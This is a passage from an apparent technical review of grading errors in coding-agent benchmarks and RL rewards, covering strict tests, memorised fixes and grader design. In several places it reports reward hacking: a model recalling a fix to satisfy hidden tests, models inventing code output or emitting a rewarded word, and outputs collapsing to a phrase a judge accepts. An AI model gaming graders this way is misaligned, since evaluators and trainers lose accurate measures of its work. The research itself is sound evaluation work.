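An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Two separate reviews then examined those 286. In one, agents that could run code in each project investigated every task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

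The flaws fell mainly into four categories:

- Overly strict tests enforce implementation details that the task statement doesn't specify.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent can't reasonably infer.
- Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes pass.

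The 30% is not a rate of false rejection, because it includes tasks with low-coverage tests, which cause false acceptances. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent-assisted review chose it for 4.1%. Subtracting these tasks leaves roughly 25% and 23%, so the two reviews agree more closely on flaws that can get correct fixes rejected than their totals suggest.

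In one broken task, the agent has to convert entries in a table of contents to text. The task statement specifies the exact spacing, and its examples begin with one space. The hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any flaws the filter missed are absent from both totals.

### Rating tests without running them

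Reviews by five or six engineers per task are expensive to repeat for every new benchmark. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Avi Aggarwal and Yiran Hu have two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the tests instead. Each model answers the study's question, whether every competent developer's correct fix would pass, with a score from 1 to 4. The score depends on the strictest thing that any fail-to-pass test requires:

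| Score | What the test checks | Example for the order service |
|---|---|---|
| 1, directly specified | behaviour that the task statement describes | cancelling A twice with B open leaves a stock of 15 |
| 2, reasonably specified | something that a careful reader would infer | a third cancellation also leaves 15 |
| 3, mildly overspecified | one of several valid choices in visible behaviour | the second cancellation returns 409 |
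| 4, significantly overspecified | how the developer wrote the fix | the code has a private function called `is_cancelled` |

A score of 3 or 4 means that some reasonable correct fix would fail. A fix that handles only the reported example and leaves the same fault for closely related inputs doesn't count as reasonable. The two models that assign the scores see the task statement and the tests, but not the rest of the project or the reference fix. A task counts as too strict only if both models give it at least a 3.

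To measure how accurate this is, Aggarwal and Hu used tasks whose tests were already known to be either too strict or sound. The strict examples were SWE-bench tasks that all three of OpenAI's annotators had marked in 2024 as likely to reject valid fixes, plus SWE-bench Pro tasks that other researchers had since repaired. The sound examples were SWE-bench Verified tasks in which the annotators had found no problem and which at least 90% of the 30 leading submissions had solved, with differing code.

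On the 206 tasks not used to develop the prompt, the two models together flagged 100 of 112 strict tasks (89%) and 4 of 94 sound ones (4%). Claude Opus 5.5 alone did equally well, while GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 18% of the sound tasks. All these tasks are clear cases, so accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

Across whole benchmarks, the method flags 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-bench Pro (35%). Adjusting for the two measured error rates lowers the Verified figure only to about 22%. The Pro figure is less certain because there was no comparable set of Pro tasks known to be sound for measuring false alarms. The models also don't have access to conventions elsewhere in the code that might settle a detail, so they might flag a fair test or miss an unfair one.

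The flags closely match the results of real agents. On average, the 30 leading submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap. Among tasks that annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes, the submissions solved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest.

In the same comparison, the models flagged 85% of the tasks that no leading submission solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of leading submissions solved. The flagged share in a sample of hard tasks can therefore be much higher than the share across all tasks.

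### Loosening the tests and grading again

A low success rate doesn't prove that the failed patches were correct, so Aggarwal and Hu loosened the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 existing patches from the leading submissions. These patches had failed fail-to-pass tests but no pass-to-pass tests, and they covered 108 of the 117 flagged tasks.

Claude Opus 5.5 edited the tests without seeing any agent's patch. Its instructions were to relax only what the task statement leaves open, and to decline if it thought the tests were fair. An edited version had to meet three conditions:

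1. At least one fail-to-pass test still fails on the unrepaired code.
2. The reference fix passes every test.
3. Patches that passed the original tests still pass.

The model produced a valid version for 93 tasks and declined the other 15. With the new tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61%) passed.

One task required Pylint to follow a common standard for where programs keep files, instead of storing data in its own folder in the user's home directory. The issue names the standard's data directory, but the original test requires the cache directory. The patches from all 30 leading submissions failed this test, and all 30 passed once it accepted other suitable locations.

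Weaker tests accept more patches whether or not the original tests were unfair, so Aggarwal and Hu also ran a control. They had Claude loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. Of the 417 failed patches on these tasks, 120 (29%) then passed. The change seems to have mostly made fair tests too loose. Five tasks supplied 96 of the 120 patches, and when Aggarwal and Hu read some of them, they found that in four of the five tasks the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related case that the deleted requirement had covered.

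In a further comparison, Claude worked on both groups of tasks without the findings from the earlier ratings and could decline to loosen the checks. It declined on all 79 control tasks but loosened the checks on 82 of the 108 flagged tasks, after which 49% of the patches on flagged tasks passed. Claude was also one of the two raters, so it was partly repeating its own opinion.

A patch that passes only the loosened tests may be wrong in the part they no longer check. For the Pylint task, the loosened test accepts any absolute path that contains the program's name and avoids the old location, including `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue doesn't support.

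The three conditions can't rule this out. In the order service, the conservation check still meets all three without order B, but it also accepts W.

If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points, and 28 of them would change rank. These gains are upper bounds for the flagged tasks, because some of the patches are probably wrong. They leave out any correct patches that failed on other tasks.

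All these audits count tasks with at least one unfair test, which isn't the same as the share of correct fixes that fail. The regrading allows a rough estimate of that share. The 30 submissions had 11,162 accepted patches. If all of these and all 1,331 newly passing patches were correct, the original tests would have rejected about 11% of correct patches. If a fifth of the accepted patches were wrong, as Yu and colleagues found with the stronger tests of *SWE-ABS*, the share would be about 13%. The share would be lower if many of the newly passing patches were wrong.

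### Writing a correct fix that fails

The most direct evidence against a strict test is a fix that follows the task statement but fails the test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) produced such fixes for SWE-Gym in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents*. SWE-Gym's builders had checked the tests only against the reference fix.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rated every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests. When either model flagged an assertion as possibly too strict, coding agents based on both models wrote alternative fixes that followed the statement but differed from the reference in the flagged detail. The researchers recorded a false rejection only if such a fix failed the tests and the model that wrote it judged it a reasonable reading of the statement. If the models disagreed, each reviewed the other's fix and they debated the case.

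The tests rejected a reasonable fix in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%). About half of these cases involved behaviour that the issue didn't ask for. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

Running the fix proves that the tests reject it, but only a model has judged whether it is correct. Two researchers checked 45 of the suspicious assertions without knowing the model's verdicts. In 33 cases, both found that neither the statement nor the code specified the detail being tested. Some of the 1,091 verdicts are probably wrong, but human reviewers would confirm a large share of them.

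As with SWE-bench Verified, the flaws were concentrated among the tasks that agents fail. In a sample of 512 tasks, the researchers excluded strict tests that they could make fair by adding to the task statement. Of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts, 74% still had tests that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Someone who keeps only the hardest tasks to challenge a strong agent may therefore be collecting unfair ones.

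### Strict checks and memorised fixes

False rejections do more damage to a comparison when they affect some agents more than others. An agent that remembers the developers' fix from its training can pass by supplying a function name or an error message that the task statement never mentions, while an agent that hasn't seen that fix can work out an equally good one and fail.

OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One was a Django task whose tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that isn't explicitly requested in the task statement. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 and identified the project as being at that stage of development. It then added the parameter because "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

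The model's reasoning showed that it knew Django's release notes. Removing the benchmark's files from the training data would not have prevented this, because the notes are public.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash returned the new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change.

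Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how common such memories are. They gave a model each task's issue piece by piece, without showing it the project, and noted when its answers included details it had not yet been given. Every model they tested did this in more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and in more than 18% it recalled actual lines of the fix or information about the tests.

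Next, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, and rearranging and rewriting code without changing what it did. The models' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same disguises barely changed success rates on tasks created after the models' release, so the drop probably wasn't just because the disguises made the tasks harder. These results show that models remember the projects. But Chen and colleagues did not examine tasks with strict tests separately, so the results don't show how many points models gain by guessing unstated requirements.

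An agent may also pass a strict test without remembering the fix, by guessing well or following a convention in the code. To distinguish these cases from memory, Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models for the unstated detail, first given the issue and the project's code, then given only the issue. If a model can name `edit_only` without the code, it is probably remembering the fix.

### Loosening the test or extending the statement

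An author who finds an unfair requirement can loosen the test or add the requirement to the task statement. SWE-Bench Pro Verified (2026) is a benchmark built from such revisions. According to Aggarwal and Hu, its makers collected 119 SWE-bench Pro tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them. In 75, the problem was a test that required a particular string, type, order or boundary behaviour that the statement didn't specify.

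Relying on public reports probably leaves many unfair tests in place. Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 57 of those 75 tasks in their original form, and they also flagged 201 of the other 656 tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

When a test already contains a fair requirement, the natural repair is to loosen the test. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested* (2026) gives the example of a Django task to deprecate a template filter, which means warning developers that it will be removed. The test requires a certain type of warning with exact wording. Checking only the type would still detect a missing warning but would accept any reasonable wording. This repair gives the agent no new information, so the task stays as hard as before. The risk is that the looser test will accept incomplete fixes, as weaker tests did in the forced control.

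Some tests can't run unless the fix defines a specific name. The Pylint test, for example, imports `get_annotation`, so the author has to either rewrite the test to inspect the finished diagram or tell the agent which name to use.

Zhang and colleagues repaired tasks mostly by extending the task statement. For each repair, they added a short list of missing requirements, had two models check that it didn't reveal the solution, and audited the task again. Only 184 of 588 repairs succeeded, and they removed the other tasks. On the repaired tasks, the small model succeeded in 2.1 more of its eight attempts on average. Its average didn't change on unmodified tasks that they measured again. Adding a single sentence to one task raised the number of successes from zero to seven.

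Higher success rates alone don't show that a repair is fair, because an addition can also do part of the agent's work. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) compares additions of different sizes. The smallest set contains only new names that both the code and the tests use, such as a function that the fix defines and a test calls. For each name, the agent gets the information a declaration would show, such as the name itself, the file and the parameters.

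On 131 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, this averaged 1.2 names per task, and GPT 5.6 Luna solved 91 tasks instead of 77. Disclosing 17.2 names per task raised the number solved only to 95. Two weaker models gained much more from the longer lists, so the extra names may have guided them towards the solution.

Descriptions of behaviour reveal more than declarations do. On 68 of the tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 10% without additions, 29% with the declarations, and 72% when the statement also described what each function should do. A language model had written these descriptions from the reference fix. Each setting ran only once per task, so small differences mean little, but a rise of more than 40 percentage points is hard to attribute to chance.

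One task in the comparison adds a function to Ansible, an automation tool. The function chooses a suitable language setting. Its declaration gives its name, its file and its two parameters. The full description, which is 13 times as long, also names the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise.

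## Choosing how strict the checks should be

Even after testing and repair, most graders still accept some incorrect work and reject some correct work, and changing a check to reduce one error often increases the other. Which error matters more depends on how people use the verdict.

### The observed pass rate

Let p be the share of an agent's fixes that are correct, r the share of correct fixes that the grader rejects, and a the share of wrong fixes that it accepts. The observed pass rate is

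q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − r − a).

If two agents face the same r and a, the first term cancels when you subtract one pass rate from the other:

q₁ − q₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − r − a).

The errors shrink the gap between the agents but don't change their order as long as r + a is below 1. When r + a equals 1, correct and wrong fixes pass equally often, so the verdict gives no information about whether a fix is correct.

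The table compares a strict and a loose grader for an agent with p = 0.80.

| | Strict: r = 0.25, a = 0.02 | Loose: r = 0.02, a = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fixes that pass | 0.600 | 0.784 |
| Wrong fixes that pass | 0.004 | 0.040 |
| Observed pass rate q | 0.604 | 0.824 |
| Share of passes that are correct | 99% | 95% |
| Share of failures that are correct fixes | 51% | 9% |
| Gap factor 1 − r − a | 0.73 | 0.78 |

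A pass from the strict grader is almost certainly right, but a failure is right only about half the time. With either grader, a true gap of 10 points appears as a gap of between 7 and 8.

The shares change with p. If only 10% of an agent's fixes are correct, 81% of the strict grader's passes are correct but only 35% of the loose grader's. A grader that works well for a strong agent can therefore be unreliable for a weak one, or for the same agent on harder tasks.

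An author can estimate both rates by having people review random samples of passes and failures. If the reviewers find that a share w of the passes are wrong and a share f of the failures are correct, then p = q(1 − w) + (1 − q)f, r = (1 − q)f / p, and a = qw / (1 − p).

### When agents face different error rates

The cancellation fails when the grader rejects correct fixes at different rates for the two agents. Suppose the strict grader rejects 25% of agent A's correct fixes but only 10% of agent B's, because B remembers names from the developers' fix. If their true success rates are 80% for A and 75% for B, their observed rates are 60.4% and 68.0%, so the weaker agent appears to lead by almost eight points.

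An overly specific test can exaggerate the effect of restrictions in the environment. In the SQLite task from Davidovich and colleagues, such a test accepted 97.2% of runs when there were no security restrictions and none under the strictest setting. With the repaired test, the acceptance rate fell by only about 17 points.

Error rates also vary between tasks. An average r of 0.25 could mean that the checks for a quarter of the tasks reject every correct fix and the checks for the rest reject none. If one agent's whole advantage comes from that quarter, the results won't show the advantage, although the formula with average rates predicts that most of it would remain.

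### How strictness accumulates

Suppose a grader enforces 20 details that the task statement leaves open, and each one rejects 2% of correct fixes. If the rejections are independent and a fix must pass every check, the grader rejects 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, of correct fixes. Fourteen such details are enough to reach the strict grader's 25%. With 20 details, the share would be lower than 33% if the same fixes failed several checks, and it could reach 40% if no fix failed more than one.

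Grounded checks don't accumulate this way, because no correct fix fails a check that works reliably and enforces only what the task requires. If the author adds three grounded checks to the loose grader, and each catches half of the wrong fixes that still pass, a falls from 0.20 to 0.025, r stays at 0.02, and the gap factor rises to 0.955. The grader is then better at both jobs. Adding checks makes it too strict only when they enforce something the task doesn't require.

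*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews studies that show both outcomes. In one study, improving the graders of tool-using agents cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing the rate of genuine success. In another, a language model wrote tests to close loopholes in coding tasks, but 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference patch.

### Ranking agents

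Checks with high error rates can still rank agents correctly if the rates are the same for every agent. For an agent with true success rate p, each percentage point of the false rejection rate r lowers the score by p points, and each point of the false acceptance rate a raises it by 1 − p points. At p = 0.80, a one-point increase in false rejections changes the score four times as much as a one-point increase in false acceptances.

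Grading errors also make close comparisons harder. With one attempt at each of n independent tasks, the standard error of the measured pass rate q is √(q(1 − q)/n). The number of tasks needed to separate two similar agents is therefore proportional to q(1 − q)/(1 − r − a)², where r is the false rejection rate and a is the false acceptance rate. When the true success rate p is 0.80, the strict grader needs nearly twice as many tasks as the loose one, but at p = 0.10 it needs about half as many. False rejections are thus the bigger problem on a benchmark that the leading agents mostly solve, and false acceptances are the bigger problem on one that they mostly fail.

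Error rates that differ between agents are worse than wrongly passing or wrongly failing all agents at the same rate, because adding tasks won't correct the difference. For a ranking, I would remove a check that favours agents with knowledge of the original fix, even if that lets a few more wrong fixes pass.

### Rewarding agents in training

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts each task several times, a grader gives each attempt a reward score, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. A common method, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average reward for the same task. In studies of this training, a false acceptance is called a false positive, and a false rejection is called a false negative.

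Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the same formula for a single reward. If the true reward is 1 or 0, the grader's average reward is *a* + (1 − *r* − *a*) × the true reward. Subtracting the group's average removes *a* and leaves a weaker version of the correct signal.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this to model how the share b of wrong attempts changes during training:

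db/dt = −η · (1 − r − a)/σ · b²(1 − b)².

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 1 − r − a is positive, b falls towards zero and the errors only slow learning down. If 1 − r − a is negative, training makes the agent worse. If every attempt is wrong (b = 1), nothing changes, because there is no correct attempt to reinforce. The agent also learns nothing from a task whose grader rejects every correct fix, since all attempts get the same reward.

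This model predicts similar results from the strict and loose graders, whose factors are 0.73 and 0.78, but the experiments suggest that false acceptances are somewhat worse than false rejections. Rad and colleagues trained a model to write Python, with errors randomly inserted into the grading to give a factor of 0.3. According to Gupta and Joshi, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

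Training can tolerate some random errors in the checks. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of attempts. At reversal rates up to 20%, the average score on other problems stayed within one percentage point of the error-free 0.890, though the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. At 30%, the score was 2.0 points lower. Reversing the results of individual attempts did more harm. At a rate of 10%, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.883 for reversing whole groups and 0.884 without errors.

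Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model attempted a problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak test suite instead accepts the same wrong program every time. That study trained models on similar problems, using either the original three tests per problem or about a hundred generated ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the weaker tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed the score on held-out problems by only 0.20. The models earned some undeserved rewards without becoming noticeably worse, possibly because each weak suite accepted different mistakes, so there was no general trick to learn.

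In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a grader that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. With an accurate grader, accuracy reached 85.6%. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning correctly and put the word at the start, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", they wrote code and made up its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

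The grader's initial error rate did not predict how much its errors harmed training. When the grader accepted answers close to the correct number on either side, learning stalled. When it accepted close answers on only one side, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the results were worse, probably because training then pushed the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

False rejections were less harmful in the same experiments. When the grader rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But false rejections still do harm. *TinyV* (2025) studied mathematics graders that reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 51.82 with the original grader and 54.46 when a second model corrected its false rejections.

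For repair tasks, this suggests removing repeatable false acceptances first. A grader that checks conservation with order A alone accepts the wrong fix W every time. An agent that learned to cap a number instead of finding the cause could earn rewards on every task whose grader has the same gap. If the tasks always required an unstated 409, the agent could learn to return it, but if the unstated details differed from task to task, it could only guess, and the rejections would act more like random noise.

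Occasionally using an accurate but expensive grader can help. When Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth training step, the models no longer levelled off early. They had to use it at every second step to prevent the collapse, and even then the models usually produced the rewarded word.

Most of this evidence is only loosely related to software repair. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no study of how grader errors affect training on long agent tasks.

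### Accepting a change into a live system

When the verdict decides whether a fix goes into service, a false acceptance can harm customers, while a false rejection usually costs a developer's time or another attempt. Let C_a be the cost of installing a wrong fix and C_r the cost of rejecting a correct one. The expected cost of the errors per submitted fix is

(1 − p)a · C_a + p · r · C_r.

At p = 0.80, the expected loss is 0.004C_a + 0.200C_r for the strict grader and 0.040C_a + 0.016C_r for the loose one. The strict grader has the lower expected loss when accepting a wrong fix is more than about 5.1 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. If each false rejection takes half an hour to sort out, the threshold is a wrong fix that causes a little over two and a half hours of work. A fix that charges customers twice would easily exceed that, but one that misplaces a label on an internal page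 might not.

Retries make false acceptances more dangerous. Suppose only 5% of an agent's attempted fixes for a task are correct, and it keeps trying until one passes. If the attempts are independent, the fix that passes is correct 66% of the time with the strict grader and 21% with the loose one. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives a related reason why a grader may not work equally well for training and selection. Training averages rewards over a group of attempts, whereas selection depends on how the grader scores the few that look best.

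### All-or-nothing or partial credit

A live system has to accept or reject each result, but a benchmark or a training reward could also give partial credit for the share of checks passed. Partial credit reduces how much strictness builds up as checks are added. With the 20 unstated details above, correct fixes would score 98% on average, while all-or-nothing grading would give a third of them zero. Partial credit also provides a training signal when no attempt passes every check.

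The problem is that a fix can score well without solving anything. Take four checks for the order service, with orders A, B and C open:

| Version | First cancellation returns units | Second changes nothing | B unchanged | C unchanged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired service | passes | fails | passes | passes | 75% |
| W, caps the stock | passes | fails | passes | passes | 75% |
| N, refuses every cancellation | fails | passes | passes | passes | 75% |
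| R1 | passes | passes | passes | passes | 100% |

An agent that does nothing gets 75%, and so does one that disables cancellation. A better rule is to require that every check that passes on the unrepaired system still passes, and to give partial credit only for what the agent has to fix. Partial credit helps when a task has several useful parts, such as correcting the cancellation code and then the affected customers' records, but the double cancellation alone has only one part.

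Wang and colleagues, who generated 1,000 simulated services, give a reward of 1.0 for a completed task and 0.1 for a partly completed one. Keeping the partial reward this small limits the incentive to stop early. All-or-nothing rewards can also work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports that training with its benchmark's pass-or-fail verdict raised Qwen3.8-27B's pass rate from 51.7% to 60.8% and a smaller model's from 5.7% to 13.3%. Neither study isolates the effect of partial credit, so the choice still depends mostly on the structure of the task.

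### Sending golden mismatches to a reviewer

A fix may differ from a golden response or golden state only because it uses another correct design. The grader can therefore fail a fix automatically when it violates an invariant or a stated goal condition, and send it to a reviewer when it violates neither but doesn't match the golden response or state.

Suppose the loose grader checks only the invariants and goal conditions, and the strict one adds golden comparisons. At p = 0.80, 60.4% of fixes pass everything and 17.6% fail the basic checks. The other 22% pass the basic checks but fail a golden comparison, so they go to the reviewer, and about five in six of them are correct. If the reviewer is always right, the combined grader has r = 0.02 and a = 0.02, each matching the lower of the two graders' rates. If the reviewer misjudges one fix in ten, both rates are still only about 4%.

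This works well in a live system, where a developer would often look at the change anyway. In a ranking, the reviewer shouldn't know which agent wrote a fix, and every agent's mismatches need the same review. Training produces too many attempts for people to read, so the reviewer has to be a model.

Wang and colleagues compared three graders for training: code alone, a language model alone, and a language model that also received the results of the code. The combination had the best or joint-best overall score for every model size on all three benchmarks. For the 14B model, the success rate on τ²-bench was 29.5% with code alone, 31.0% with the language model alone and 39.0% with both. The code-only grader gave no partial credit, though, so part of its disadvantage may come from the reward scale.

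Their reviewer cost about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 attempts. When a similar model judged 100 recorded attempts five times each, 9.2% of the rewards flipped. Consistent mistakes are a bigger risk, since an agent may learn to cause them. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted. For repair tasks, it seems safer to let a model reviewer excuse a mismatch with the golden output but never a broken invariant.

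### Accepting several golden responses

Storing more than one correct reply prevents some false rejections without needing a reviewer. If 75% of correct fixes answer the second cancellation with 409, 20% return 200 with the order, and 5% do something else, then using only the 409 reply as the golden response rejects 25% of correct fixes. Adding the 200 reply reduces that to 5%. Each of the remaining replies is rare, so storing more of them helps little.

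The author should store complete replies, keeping each status code with its body. If the grader checks them separately, it will also accept a 200 with R1's error message, which no correct fix produced. Each accepted reply can also let wrong fixes through, as R2's does with W, so the grader still needs the checks on stored data.

A list of accepted replies works well with a reviewer. When the reviewer approves a new reply, the author can add it to the list, rerun the known wrong fixes and regrade earlier submissions. Without regrading, later agents would face a more lenient grader than earlier ones.

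### How much to tell the agent after a failure

An agent that learns why its fix failed can often repair it, and even a pass or fail result alone helped one model in *BACKENDFORGE*. But each extra attempt gives a wrong fix another chance to pass. If an agent submits five different wrong fixes and the grader judges each independently, the chance that at least one passes is 67% with the loose grader and 10% with the strict one.

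Agents being ranked should all get the same number of attempts and the same feedback, and both should be published with the score. In training, the reward already provides some feedback, and a message that reveals the expected value could teach the agent to copy that value.

In live use, withholding the reason a check failed mostly wastes time. A useful message describes the problem in the task statement's terms, for example "a repeated cancellation changed the stock while another order was open". The author can keep a separate set of checks that never produces messages and run it once, after the agent has passed the others. If a fix fails these checks, a person should look at it, because sending the reason back to the agent would reveal what they test.
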